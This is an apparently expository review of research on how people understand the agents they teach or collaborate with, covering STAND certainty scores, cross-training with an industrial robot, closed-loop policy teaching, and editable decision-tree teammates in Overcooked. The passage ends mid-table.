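Suppose the only columns that needed a carry in the first few additions were the rightmost ones. Two rules then fit the author's marks equally well: "carry if the column adds up to ten or more" and "carry from the rightmost column". An ordinary decision tree would pick one of them, possibly at random, without indicating that the other also fit. STAND keeps both, along with others that separate right from wrong steps almost as well. If the middle column of the next problem adds up to 13, only the first rule leads to a carry, so the certainty score is low. Once the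 author marks the carry as correct, the rule about the rightmost column no longer fits.

Weitekamp, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *STAND*, describe the calculation in detail in a version revised in February 2026, which uses a scale from 0 to 1. The algorithm sorts past examples into groups that share a label, such as "correct". It then sees which groups a new step $x$ falls into and multiplies two numbers:

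$$\text{Cert}(\text{correct} \mid x) = \text{Cert}_S(\text{correct} \mid x) \times \text{Agr}_G(x)$$

$\text{Cert}_S$ depends on the labels of those groups and on how many of each group's common features the new step has. $\text{Agr}_G$ is the fraction of the alternative conditions leading to those groups that the step meets. Suppose a new step falls into a single group of correct steps, has four of the five features common to that group and meets three of the four alternative conditions. If the features and conditions are weighted equally, the certainty is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Although the step fell only into a group of correct steps, its score is well below 1 because it differs from the examples the author has marked.

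This is more informative than the uncertainty bar that Li and colleagues added to TAMER, which fell whenever the trainer pressed a key, whether or not the feedback was right. But STAND learns only from the author's marks, so if the author marks a wrong step as correct and the rules come to fit that mark, AI2T may assign high certainty to a mistake.

In simulations with a perfect author, steps that STAND rated 100% certain were correct 99.8% of the time in addition and every time in fractions. Steps rated at least 90% certain were correct 93.2% of the time in addition and 95.7% in fractions. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, did slightly better on this test. Weitekamp and colleagues prefer STAND because its certainty scores more often rose for correct steps and fell for wrong ones as training went on.

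Even so, in simulations these scores moved in the wrong direction more often than not during the first 60 training problems, and nobody in the later of the two user studies taught more than 14. The simulations used a version of AI2T that did not combine steps into procedures, so the scores that participants saw may have been better. But a picture of the full version after two demonstrations on a fraction problem shows two wrong steps, each with a certainty of 97%. A user who trusted the scores that early would have learned something false about the agent.

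### Could authors tell when AI2T was ready?

Weitekamp and colleagues ran two studies with ten people each, nearly all of them graduate students. Participants taught AI2T long addition and then fraction arithmetic, starting from scratch each time. Two people in the first study spent so long on addition that they did not go on to fractions. Participants stopped teaching when they believed AI2T would behave correctly and completely on any new problem. The researchers then tested it on 100 problems, which showed whether that belief was right.

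The first study used an early version that learned each step separately. It showed every possible order of steps as a separate path, and some people found it tedious to mark 24 situations in a single fraction problem. The second study used the full version, which grouped steps that could come in any order and listed all the proposed steps in one place.

| | First study, addition | First study, fractions | Second study, addition | Second study, fractions |
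|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Agents that were 100% complete | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Median completeness | 95% | 89% | 100% | 99% |
| Lowest completeness | 57% | 38% | 89% | 39% |
| Median time in minutes | 29.5 | 32 | 22 | 22 |

(The published median for addition in the first study is 28 minutes, which seems to leave out the tenth participant.)

The second group's teaching results are impressive because six of its ten members had little programming experience and the group taught the ordinary method of addition. The first group taught an easier variant, in which pupils write a 0 when there is nothing to carry. The researchers answered questions and told people when they were teaching a different procedure from the intended one, but gave no advice on when to stop.

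Authors correctly judged their agent complete in 5 of 18 cases in the first study and 13 of 20 in the second. This doesn't show that the second group judged its agents better, because an agent that learns quickly is more likely to be complete whenever its author stops. In the second study, everyone began addition with the same seven problems, and two or three more were usually enough, so stopping after a dozen would mostly have been right. For fractions, authors chose all the problems themselves, and half of them were wrong to think their agent was complete.

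Some of these were near misses. One agent reached 98.9%, and its author might well have estimated its completeness accurately if asked for a percentage. Two others reached only about 40%. Their authors had made mistakes during training and never tracked them down, so even after watching their agents solve problems for nearly 20 minutes, they believed the agents were complete when they would go wrong in most situations.

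The other three authors who fell short in fractions probably taught too few problems. One of them knew that AI2T had become faster at learning in the months before the study, and the researchers suspect this led the person to underestimate how much training it needed. This is only one case, but the explanation is plausible. If it is correct, a false belief about how an agent learns led directly to worse teaching.

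The certainty scores were meant to prevent such misjudgements. The researchers deliberately never pointed them out, and in the first study nobody mentioned them. In the second, five people noticed the scores and four considered them when deciding whether to stop. One of the four said they would have stopped earlier had they not seen low scores on problems they thought AI2T could already solve. The scores seem to have corrected at least this participant's belief about the agent.

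The numbers aren't enough to confirm that it did so in general. Three of the four people who used the scores trained complete agents in both subjects, compared with two of the other six. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time. People who used the scores also taught only slightly more fraction problems on average, 15.8 against 15. Weitekamp and colleagues say that stronger evidence would require a randomised experiment. Such an experiment could hide the scores from half the participants and ask everyone to estimate their agent's completeness before the test. This would show whether the scores improve people's judgement as well as their agents.

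Even an author who uses the scores perfectly may gain only the functional knowledge that a low score means AI2T needs more teaching. In these studies, the interface showed authors which steps AI2T would take in the current problem, but not the hierarchy of rules that produced those steps.

### Learning where to click

Participants in the AI2T studies taught at most two subjects, which gave them little chance to get better at teaching. In *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2021), Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues gave 800 online workers more practice with a much simpler learner. Each person saw a square map with regions in three colours and could click eight points. After every click, the computer learned the colour of that point, guessed the colour of every other point and drew the borders it had guessed in black over the map. The score was the percentage of the map it had right. After one practice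 map, people taught twelve more in random order, which took about ten minutes in all.

Half the participants taught a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point on the map the colour of the closest clicked point. Its border between two clicks of different colours therefore lies halfway between them. If the real border is at column 30 of a 64-column map, clicks at columns 20 and 50 of the same row put the classifier's border at column 35, while clicks at 20 and 40 put it at 30. Clicking at equal distances on either side of a border is therefore a useful habit.

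The other half taught a decision tree, which classifies each point using questions such as "is this point left of column 30?" Its borders run only horizontally and vertically. One more click can change which question comes first, and so move borders in a distant part of the map.

Nobody received an explanation of either algorithm. The researchers compared the participants with simulated teachers who clicked at random:

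- With nearest neighbour, people did no better than random clicking on the first map but did significantly better on all eleven that followed.
- With the decision tree, people beat random clicking from the start (p < 0.0001), but their lead did not grow significantly with practice (p = 0.581).

A direct comparison, adjusted for how well random clicking worked with each algorithm, also showed faster improvement with nearest neighbour (p = 0.026), though the effect was small (partial η² = 0.006).

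These results come from participants who could see their earlier clicks on the map. Those who could not improved more slowly, and with nearest neighbour they beat random clicking only from the seventh map onwards. The researchers suggest that seeing the clicks helped because a nearest-neighbour classifier consists only of the clicked points, while those points relate less directly to a tree of questions.

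This is some of the better evidence that people can learn an agent's habits by teaching it. Each person saw the maps in a different order, so the later maps can't simply have been easier. General familiarity with the screen would have helped both groups, so it can't easily explain why one improved faster. The conditions were much better for learning than in the AuPair study, because each click had an immediate, visible effect and the same clicks always produced the same map.

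But the improvement was in teaching scores. Someone could learn to click on both sides of a border without knowing that the line falls halfway between the clicks. That person would do well on the maps but badly on a prediction test. Göpfert and colleagues did not ask participants to predict where the next line would appear. They also had no participants who only watched another person's clicks, so a careful observer might have learned as much as someone who taught.

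The decision-tree result is harder to interpret. People may have learned nothing about the tree because its reaction to a click was too hard to follow, or they may have started with good guesses and had less to gain from practice. There are also signs of a small practice effect. In the group that could not see its clicks, scores with the tree differed between earlier and later maps (p = 0.013), which the researchers think may reflect lower scores on the first five maps.

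Göpfert and colleagues call an algorithm intuitive if people get better at teaching it without being given an explanation. By that definition, an algorithm that everyone taught perfectly on the first attempt would not be intuitive, because nobody could improve. Their results are therefore better read as showing which algorithm people can figure out through practice than which one is easier to teach.

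### When a robot only appears to learn

The map exercise made learning visible by redrawing the borders after every click. Many robots give their teachers less to go on, or give misleading signs. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, published in August, propose a scale for how closely a robot's learning follows the teaching:

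- **No coupling:** the robot takes part in the lesson but learns nothing from it.
- **Singular coupling:** the robot updates once, usually after the session.
- **Iterative coupling:** it updates after each episode or part of the task.
- **Step coupling:** it updates continuously as the lesson goes on.

Hybrid systems combine these, for example by adjusting a robot's grip at once but its route planning only overnight.

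To apply the scale, a researcher records when the robot actually updates, then works out when the teacher would think it had. The two times can easily differ, because a teacher may notice nothing until many small updates add up to a visible change. Dallas and colleagues argue that people expect learning to happen during a lesson because human pupils usually seem to learn then.

They tried the scale on 20 papers from the reference list of an earlier review. In some of these experiments, scripted movements or gaze made the robot look as if it was learning when it was not. People still adapted to it by exaggerating their actions, changing their timing or altering their demonstrations. The observers studied by Hilpert and colleagues also judged a learner by its movements, but the robots they watched really were learning. None of the 20 papers described a robot with true step coupling. The closest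 was a robot whose gaze made it appear to learn continuously while its internal model stayed the same.

The researchers call their review preliminary, and its account of what teachers perceived is largely indirect. They classified perceived learning by how each robot conveyed its updates rather than by asking the teachers. Several of their conclusions about which kind of coupling works best also draw on the same few experiments, in which other factors varied.

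One experiment they discuss, by Hou and colleagues (2023), compared two robots that both learned only after the teaching session. One of them changed position between demonstrations, which made it seem to be learning during the session. People who taught that robot considered varied examples more important, and the robot learned better. The apparent learning may have helped them teach, even though it gave them a less accurate idea of when the robot learned. So when trainers change how they teach an agent, they may be responding to a false impression of it, even when the change works.

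## Swapping roles with a robot in cross-training

Someone who teaches a robot by example usually remains the teacher throughout. In cross-training, the person and the robot do a job together, swap roles, then swap back, and repeat this several times. The method comes from human teams, whose members learn about a colleague's work by doing it for a while. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, adapted it for a person and an industrial robot. They wanted the two to end up with similar ideas of who does what and when. They aimed for similarity more than accuracy, citing earlier research in which human teams with similar mental models did better than teams whose models were more accurate but less alike.

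### Working together, then changing places

The person puts screws into three positions on a workbench, and the robot, called Abbie, drills each one. Some people prefer to place all the screws from right to left and then have them drilled in the same order, while others want each screw drilled before they place the next.

Nikolaidis and Shah describe what Abbie knows as a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

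- $S$, the possible states of the workbench
- $A$, the actions Abbie can take
- $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that the workbench goes from state $s$ to state $s'$ if Abbie takes action $a$
- $R(s,a)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$

In this model, only the person's actions make the next state uncertain, so $T$ represents how Abbie expects the person to act. Abbie's own role is its policy $\pi$, which the software calculates from $T$ and $R$.

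In the *forward phase*, the person places screws and Abbie drills, as they will on the real job. The software counts what the person does in each situation and updates $T$. The designer has it start with some imaginary observations, and the more there are, the more slowly a new person's habits change the estimate.

In the *rotation phase*, the person does the drilling. Each time they take action $a$ in state $s$, the software raises its reward by a constant $r$:

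$$R(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + r$$

If $r$ is large enough, a single demonstration can change what Abbie does in that state. The software then calculates a new policy, and the next forward phase begins.

While the person drills, Abbie places the screws, choosing its moves at random according to the probabilities in $T$. This shows the person how Abbie has modeled their behavior. If Abbie places the screws in an order the person never uses, the person could tell that the model is wrong. Someone who only gives rewards has no way of seeing this. The researchers did not ask whether anyone noticed such errors.

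### Measuring whether the two models agree

After training, participants went through the job state by state, choosing where to place a screw and what they would prefer Abbie to do. The *similarity* score is the share of the required drilling actions on which the action they preferred matched Abbie's policy. Suppose a job has two screws, and the person wants Abbie to drill each one as soon as it is in place. If Abbie waits after the first screw but drills promptly after the second, the score is 1/2.

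This score can rise to 1 either because Abbie learns to drill promptly or because the person decides that waiting is better. It also doesn't measure how well the person predicts Abbie's actions, since someone who knew that Abbie would wait, but wished it wouldn't, would still score 1/2.

The measure of *convergence* is how uncertain Abbie is about the person's next move. Nikolaidis and Shah use the entropy rate:

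$$H = -\sum_{s}\mu(s)\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\,\log T(s,\pi(s),s')$$

Here, $\mu(s)$ is how often state $s$ occurs, and $\pi$ is the policy that the person said they preferred after training. In an example with a single state, Abbie drills the first screw and the person either places the next one or waits. Each move starts with one imaginary observation, so both have a probability of 0.5 and the entropy (using base-2 logarithms) is 1 bit. If the person places the next screw in all three training rounds, the probabilities become 4/5 and 1/5, and the entropy falls by 28% to −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2), or 0.72 bits. If they place it twice and wait once, the probabilities are 3/5 and 2/5, and the entropy falls only to 0.97 bits.

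The entropy rate measures how well Abbie can anticipate the person, whereas a test of the person's mental model would measure the reverse. The entropy rate also depends on how quickly Abbie learns. The software records the person's response separately for each of Abbie's actions, so if Abbie keeps waiting when the person wants it to drill, the estimate for "drill" stays at 50:50 and the entropy stays at 1 bit, however predictable the person is.

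### The experiment with 36 people

The 36 participants, recruited at MIT, first described how they wanted to do the job. The researchers then gave Abbie a starting policy that clearly differed from this preference. Participants trained a virtual Abbie by either cross-training or interactive reinforcement learning. In the latter, they rated each of its actions as good, neutral or bad, much as Sophie's trainers did. Finally, everyone did the job with the real robot.

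| | Cross-training | Rewards | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | 0.96 | 0.75 | < 0.01 |
| Time both were moving | 5.44 s | 3.18 s | 0.02 |
| Time the person was idle | 7.19 s | 10.17 s | 0.04 |
| Time the robot was idle | 4.61 s | 9.22 s | 0.04 |
| "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 | < 0.01 |
| "Abbie perceives accurately what my preferences are" (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 2.76 | < 0.01 |

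These differences are large; the gap in trust, for example, is about 1.1 standard deviations. Nikolaidis and Shah report that cross-training cut the person's idle time by 41%, and MIT News repeated the figure, but the averages in their paper give a cut of 29%. The 41% is how much longer the reward group idled than the cross-training group.

The times come from only the 20 people who said they preferred to place the next screw while Abbie was drilling. This makes the comparison fairer, because someone who wants to take turns with the robot will be idle for longer however well it behaves. It also leaves a small sample. An analyst who didn't know each person's group measured the first two times from video.

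Abbie's uncertainty also fell further with cross-training (p = 0.04) among the 28 people whose preference for how to do the job stayed the same throughout. The other eight, who changed their preference, are the most likely to have adapted to the robot, so leaving them out makes this result even less informative about what people learned. *Human-Robot Interactive Planning using Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2012) describes an earlier experiment, which took place entirely in a virtual environment. Cross-training also did better there, both on convergence (p = 0.02) and on whether people thought the robot had followed their preferences (p = 0.01).

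### Who did the learning?

Julie Shah told MIT News that she and Nikolaidis attribute the benefit of cross-training to the person, who can adapt to what the robot is capable of and learn what it is likely to do by switching roles with it. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a later account of the same research, instead emphasizes that the robot learns an individual model of each teammate.

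Differences in how the robot learned could explain most of the results. If Abbie has four options in some state and picks a wrong one, a bad rating rules out that one and leaves three, while a demonstration identifies the right one immediately. The cross-trained Abbie also planned ahead using a model of the person, while the Abbie trained by rewards used a version of SARSA that has no such model. A robot that has learned what its partner wants will score higher on similarity, keep its partner waiting less and deserve more trust, even if its partner has learned nothing.

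There is a little evidence that what people knew about the robot mattered. The researchers noticed that some participants stood idle because they weren't sure what Abbie would do next, and others because Abbie had not learned their preference. The two causes are hard to separate, since a robot that has learned the wrong policy is also harder to anticipate. In his 2014 thesis, *Computational formulation, modeling and evaluation of human-robot team training techniques*, Nikolaidis found that the learned policies were not robust if people changed their behaviour after training, so the robot's success depended on its partner keeping the same habits.

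The experimenters could have separated the two explanations, because everyone had described their preferred method before training. They could have programmed that preference into Abbie for two new groups, one that swapped roles with it and one that only practised placing screws beside it. Both groups would have worked with the same robot, so any difference between them would have come from swapping. As with the moved rug, a prediction test should include states that the preferred method never reaches, such as a screw in the wrong position.

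### When the agent teaches the person

The robot might also teach people its policy directly. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) tested this in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* with an agent that had finished learning, so nothing people did changed its policy. The agent showed people what it does, tested them and responded to their mistakes.

One of its tasks is to deliver a package across a grid. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 3 for mud, and gains 3.5 for recharging its battery. People know that these three things matter, but not how much each one counts. The agent first takes a detour of two extra steps to avoid some mud. If $w$ is the list of points and $\mu$ counts how much mud, recharging and walking each route involves, the detour can be the better route only if:

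$$w^{\top}(\mu_{\text{detour}} - \mu_{\text{direct}}) \ge 0$$

The detour has one less patch of mud and two more steps, so this becomes $-w_{\text{mud}} + 2w_{\text{step}} \ge 0$. Since a step is worth −1, the penalty for mud must be at least 2 points. The person may still think the penalty is 10, so the agent next shows a case where it crosses the mud because the detour would take four extra steps. From this, the person can infer that the penalty is at most 4.

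To decide what to show, the software keeps a large set of guesses about what the person might believe. After each demonstration, it reduces the weight of guesses that don't fit, taking more weight from those that fit worse. A wrong test answer suggests the person missed the point, so the software shifts weight back towards the mistaken beliefs. It then looks for a demonstration in which someone with those beliefs would expect the wrong route.

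Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people online and analysed the results of 204, with 68 in each of three groups. The first group saw only demonstrations, chosen in advance. The second also took a test after each lesson and saw the right answer if they got it wrong. The third group had the full closed loop, so they also received an extra demonstration after a mistake and further tests until they succeeded. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group. Everyone learned the delivery task and a harder one, in which collecting a skateboard first lowers the agent's penalty for moving. Arbitrary shapes and colours replaced the mud and the skateboard so that people could not rely on common sense.

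For the prediction test, participants drew the route they thought the agent would take in six new grids per task. The score was *regret*, the number of points by which their route fell short of the best one:

- Demonstrations alone led to an average regret of 0.42.
- Tests and feedback reduced it to 0.29, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups.
- The full closed loop reduced it to 0.24, which is 43% lower than demonstrations alone (p = 0.027).

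Nearly all the benefit came from the skateboard task, where regret was 0.33 with the full loop and 0.62 with demonstrations alone (p = 0.014). On the delivery task, the averages imply a gap of about 0.07. The software scales down the points so that the squares of the three weights add up to 1, which makes one delivery step worth about 0.21. If regret is in the same units, people's delivery routes were worse than the agent's by less than one wasted step on average, so they had little left to learn.

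This is much better evidence of understanding than the similarity score in cross-training, because people had to predict an agent whose policy they had not chosen. But the groups with tests had also practised drawing routes, while the people who saw only demonstrations first drew them in the final test, so some of the advantage may come from practice. The study also can't show that the extra demonstrations after mistakes were worth adding to ordinary tests and feedback.

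People couldn't tell that they had learned more, as their ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.41). They did rate their understanding lower on the harder task. With the skateboard, people who had tests but no extra help found the teaching less usable than people who had no tests did (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5, p = 0.006). Several of them wanted more demonstrations, and it may be frustrating to keep discovering that you are wrong without help.

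### Being taught, practising and training

An agent that teaches its own policy can choose the situations in which people are most likely to be wrong about it. Trainers choose situations for themselves and may never see these, as when a user always steers an agent away from a cliff edge that is actually safe. But closed-loop teaching depends on conditions that training often doesn't meet. The policy has to stay the same, which it may not if a household robot is still learning about a rug, and it has to follow from a few features that people can recognise.

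Training an agent can also make it unnecessary to learn how it behaves. By the end of cross-training, Abbie's policy matched 96% of the actions people wanted, so they could predict it fairly well from their own preferences. People taught by Lee and colleagues' agent had to learn priorities that were not their own. A fair comparison would therefore give both kinds of learner the same finished agent and test them on cases where its behaviour differs from what a trainer would want, but neither experiment did this.

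*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) makes a related comparison between reading about an agent and practising with it. Sixty people flew a simulated aircraft alongside another flown by a rule-based agent, which they could command but not train. Beforehand, twenty read a six-page description of the agent, twenty had a practice round with it, and twenty had neither. All sixty then flew four rounds and answered three questions about what the agent would do.

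The readers averaged 1.85 correct answers out of three, the people who had practised 1.84, and the control group 1.50 (p = 0.37). If all three questions had two possible answers, as the published example does, the control group did no better than guessing, even after sixteen minutes of working with the agent. People may therefore not learn an agent's rules just by using it. But a three-question quiz is too short to establish that reading and practice teach equally well, and the control group also got practice during its four rounds.

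The interviews suggest that readers gained structural knowledge of the agent, while people who had practised gained functional knowledge. Readers more often explained the agent's actions by its internal processes, though eight of them needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. People who had practised talked more about its behaviour and were more willing to let it fly on its own. Some participants without a background in AI also assumed that every machine-learning system keeps learning as it runs, which could lead people to think they are training an agent when they aren't.

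### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the cross-training experiment with a prediction test. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015) describes the method more fully and again compares it with standard reinforcement learning. Later work has used parts of the idea.

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people played a game with an AI in which one partner, the "brain", chose a piece and the other, the "hand", decided how to move it. When some players thought the move was obvious, they picked the role that would let them probe the AI's reasoning or competence, and used what they saw to choose later roles. Abbie's trainers couldn't do this because they switched on a fixed schedule. But probing takes effort. One player said being the brain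 meant "double thinking", because he had to choose a piece and also work out what the AI would do with it, and that he went back to being the hand when time was short.

Two works from 2025 build more directly on Lee and colleagues' approach. The same three researchers wrote *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication*, and Narayan wrote *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis that Admoni co-supervised. Narayan notes that people's understanding of complicated policies seems to level off even after several kinds of help, and suggests this may be partly because they see only correct behaviour. School pupils often remember mathematics better if they have to find and fix the mistakes in a worked solution, so Narayan showed people a robot taking a wrong route and asked them to correct it to match the robot's real policy.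 Her findings suggest that seeing these mistakes and explaining their own predictions help people remember the policy over time. The people who predicted best reasoned backwards from the robot's route to what it must be rewarded for.

Narayan's participants made corrections much as a robot's trainer does, but their corrections had to match what the robot already does rather than what they wanted it to do. This forces people to think about the robot's policy, whereas a trainer can make a good correction while thinking only about the rug.

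## Editing a teammate's decision tree

Narayan's participants had to study the robot's policy because they couldn't change it. Letting people edit a policy is another way to make them look at it. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Munje and colleagues, 2024), some players of a cooperative cooking game opened their AI teammate's policy as a decision tree between rounds, changed it and then played alongside the revised teammate.

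In the game Overcooked-AI, two cooks share a score and have 200 time steps to make and deliver as many soups as they can. The researchers first tried an existing AI in a ring-shaped kitchen with a counter in the middle. When the human cook passed onions across the counter, the AI froze for about 80% of the rest of the round, and the team scored 0. When the person gave up and walked round the ring as the AI did, the team scored 40. Even a player who knew exactly why the AI froze could only have adapted to its behavior, because players had no way to change it.

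### How to train a readable tree

Here, the tree's yes-or-no questions lead to end points, or *leaves*, which give the agent's response. Reinforcement learning improves a policy through many small adjustments, which are hard to make to a strict yes or no. Paleja and colleagues therefore used a tree that has soft answers while it learns:

$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(w^{\top}x-b)}}$$

Here, $x$ lists 13 facts about the kitchen as ones and zeros, such as whether the agent is holding an onion. The weights $w$ set how much each fact matters, $b$ is a threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the answer changes from no to yes. Suppose only the onion fact has a nonzero weight, with $w = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 4$. If the agent is holding an onion, the answer is 0.88, or 88% yes. Raising the weight to 1.1 makes it 92%, and training can use small changes like this to adjust the weights. When the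 agent acts, the software keeps one fact per question and rounds the answer to yes or no, so the agent follows a single branch. The software ignores the rounding when it calculates updates.

Each leaf holds probabilities for whole tasks, such as "get an onion", and a route planner turns the chosen task into steps. A single fixed task per leaf would be easier to read, but trees of that kind didn't learn to play as well. The researchers added a penalty to concentrate each leaf's probabilities on a few tasks. (As printed, the penalty adds up the probabilities in a leaf, which always come to 1, so it presumably applies to the raw scores behind them.)

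Small trees also learned badly, so the researchers trained trees with 256 leaves and then removed the branches that the agent could never reach. For example, if the agent's answer to one question shows that it is holding an onion, a later question about the same onion has only one possible answer, so the other branch can be removed. This pruning left two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other without changing what the agent did. The first teammate's choice of task therefore depended on a single question. Players who opened the tree saw the agent's actual policy, except for its routes.

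### From a click to a changed teammate

Suppose a teammate has a very simple tree:

- If it is holding an onion, it puts the onion in a pot (90%) or on the counter (10%).
- If it isn't, it gets an onion.

The player has tomatoes and wants to make mixed soups, which earn 50 points instead of the 30 for soups with one ingredient. So after the round, the player clicks on the first leaf and swaps its two probabilities. In the next round, the software checks the same facts as before. When the teammate is holding an onion, the software reaches the edited leaf and draws a task from it. The teammate now takes the onion to the counter nine times out of ten.

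The teammate's hands are then empty, so the second leaf applies and it goes to get an onion. If the nearest onion is the one it just put down, it may pick it up again, much as the edited robot in the rug grid moved back and forth between two squares. The player can fix this by replacing the second leaf with the question "Is there an onion on the counter?" and having the teammate get a dish if the answer is yes.

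To make the first change with rewards, a trainer would have to wait until the agent happened to put an onion on the counter, reward it, and repeat this without knowing how many rewards were enough. Someone editing the tree can change the rule at once, read it before and after, and restore the old numbers. They also know that the other leaf hasn't changed, so if the teammate behaves differently in the next round, the edit is the likely reason. A single surprising action may still be one that the tree gives a one-in-ten chance.

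A player editing the tree has to work out which rule is causing the problem and what to put in its place. A small tree also can't express every rule. The interface allowed at most four questions in a row, so a tree had at most 16 leaves and no decision could depend on more than four of the 13 facts. These facts covered the pots, the counters and what the cooks were holding, but not where anyone was standing, so a player couldn't write a rule such as "keep out of my way".

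Some limits come from the facts chosen for the tree, and designers can add more facts. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an Overcooked agent whose tree also uses the last task its teammate completed, which gives it a little memory. In one example, the software found a faulty branch that could make the agent pick up a dish while the pot still needed preparing. People can read the tree before and after such a refinement, but they don't have to find the fault themselves.

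### Five kinds of teammate

Paleja and colleagues recruited 50 people aged 18 to 32, mostly engineering students, and randomly assigned ten to each of five groups:

| Group | Teammate's policy | What happened between rounds | Could players see the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led modification | Tree | The player edited it | Yes |
| AI-led modification | Tree | The software retrained it | Yes |
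| Fixed and visible | Tree | It stayed the same | Yes |
| Fixed and hidden | Tree | It stayed the same | No |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Neural network | It stayed the same | No |

In the AI-led group, the software built a model of the player from recent rounds, then spent five minutes retraining the tree to work with that model. It kept the new tree only if it outperformed the old one in simulation. Fictitious Co-Play is an existing method that trains a neural network with a varied set of simulated partners.

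Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens, in random order, and the researchers asked them to aim for their highest score in the last round. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separated the cooks, so they had to pass things to each other. In Optional Collaboration, they could work alone or share ingredients to make mixed soups. Before the experiment, the researchers tested the trained agents with simulated partners and, in the second kitchen, also programmed two pairs of cooks by hand:

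| Average team score without human players | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with its training partner | 315 | 171 |
| Neural network with its training partner | 403 | 295 |
| Programmed cooks working separately | – | 306 |
| Programmed cooks sharing ingredients | – | 408 |

The neural network was therefore already better at cooking before any participant worked with it. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that this confounds the comparison between readable and opaque teammates, and they attribute the difference in skill to neural networks being easier to train.

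### Did editing make better teams?

In Forced Coordination, players' best scores were significantly higher with the neural network than in any of the four decision-tree groups. The human-led group's scores dropped after the first round and later rose, although no group improved significantly from the first round to the last. The researchers compare this pattern to a 1965 model of human teams, in which performance dips while members work out their roles. The first edits may also have broken a working policy. Results varied widely among editors, and several outscored the best neural-network team in rounds three and four.

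Editing worked better in Optional Collaboration. The human-led group's best scores were significantly higher than those of the other three tree groups (p < 0.05 for each). The neural network also beat those three (p < 0.001 for each), but its lead over the human-led group was not significant, though with ten people per group the study could easily have missed a real difference. No group came close to the 408 points that the programmed cooks earned by sharing.

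Counting each player's best round may favour editing, because a player who tries several policies has more chances of finding a good one. The evidence for editing is weaker in the last round, for which players were told to aim for a high score, because the human-led group was significantly ahead of only the group with the fixed, visible tree.

The human-led and AI-led groups both improved significantly from the first round to the last in this kitchen (p < 0.01 for each). Paleja and colleagues point out that both had a readable policy that could change. However, the players in the AI-led group changed nothing themselves, so a team can improve without its human member learning how to shape the agent. No group had a tree that changed where players couldn't see it, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the changes helped.

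### What the measures say about understanding

The scores measure how well the team cooked. None of the other measures tested a player's mental model of the teammate, for example by asking what the teammate would do in a new situation.

The comparison most relevant to understanding is between the two groups with the fixed tree, because they had the same teammate and only one group could see its policy. Seeing the policy did not measurably improve scores. Players who saw the tree may have understood it but been unable to do much with that knowledge, or those who couldn't see it may have worked out the policy by watching because it was so simple.

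Subjective ratings did not differ between the groups in Forced Coordination. In Optional Collaboration, players rated teamwork as more fluent with a tree they had edited than with the AI-led tree or the hidden tree (p < 0.01 for both). They also trusted the neural network more than either of those trees (p < 0.05 for both). The ratings generally followed the scores. No rating differed significantly between the edited tree, which players could read and change, and the neural network, which was opaque but cooked well.

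The effort of editing is harder to judge because the researchers gave players a workload questionnaire after each round but report no results from it. Sessions averaged 71 minutes (standard deviation 20), and the researchers attribute the variation to the extra work of understanding and changing policies. The editing interface's usability scores averaged 58, with some above 75 and others below 35.

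People familiar with decision trees improved more in Optional Collaboration (p < 0.01) and scored higher in the last round. Paleja and colleagues infer from this that readable models may suit people with an engineering background. But the last-round analysis included the two groups that never saw a tree, so familiarity with trees may partly reflect a more general skill.

A prediction test for editors would have to cover more than the rule they had just written, since they could just repeat that rule. Researchers could hide the tree and ask what the teammate would do in situations where the edit affects another part of the policy, such as after it puts the onion on the counter. A yoked observer who had seen the same tree, edits and rounds could take the same test.

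### Reading a tree while watching the agent

There is better evidence that seeing a decision tree helps people predict an agent, but it comes from people who only watched. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration* (Paleja, 2023), a doctoral thesis, describes an experiment in which 48 people watched a simulated robot help a player build a house in *Minecraft*. Each person saw one version with no explanation, one with a short phrase about the robot's current decision and one with its decision tree. Every two minutes, the experimenters stopped the game, blanked the display and asked questions, including what the robot would do next or what it would do in a different situation.

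People predicted the robot's behavior significantly better with the tree than with no explanation (p < 0.05). The short phrase helped them understand its current decisions, but Paleja reports no such gain in prediction. The researchers wrote these trees by hand, and each had only four leaves.

In a second experiment, 30 people with *Minecraft* experience built the house with the robot themselves. The slower builders finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the tree gave them no such benefit. The faster builders took longer with explanations, which Paleja thinks distracted them. The researchers divided people into these two groups after seeing how fast they built alone, so the difference needs confirming. Participants overall still rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent than the one with no explanation. A tree can therefore help someone predict an agent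 when they have time to study it, but hinder them when they are busy.

### A document, a practice round or neither

The aircraft experiment by Bowers and colleagues, whose sixty participants read about an agent, practised with it or did neither, shows how little people may retain even from a full description. The participant's aircraft and the agent's had to identify targets and the weapons of hostile ones. Left to itself, the agent flew to the nearest suitable target, and it favoured a quarter of the map only if that quarter had at least seven more unknown targets than any other. The three quiz questions tested rules like these:

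| Would the agent… | Control | Read the document | Practised |
|---|---|---|---|
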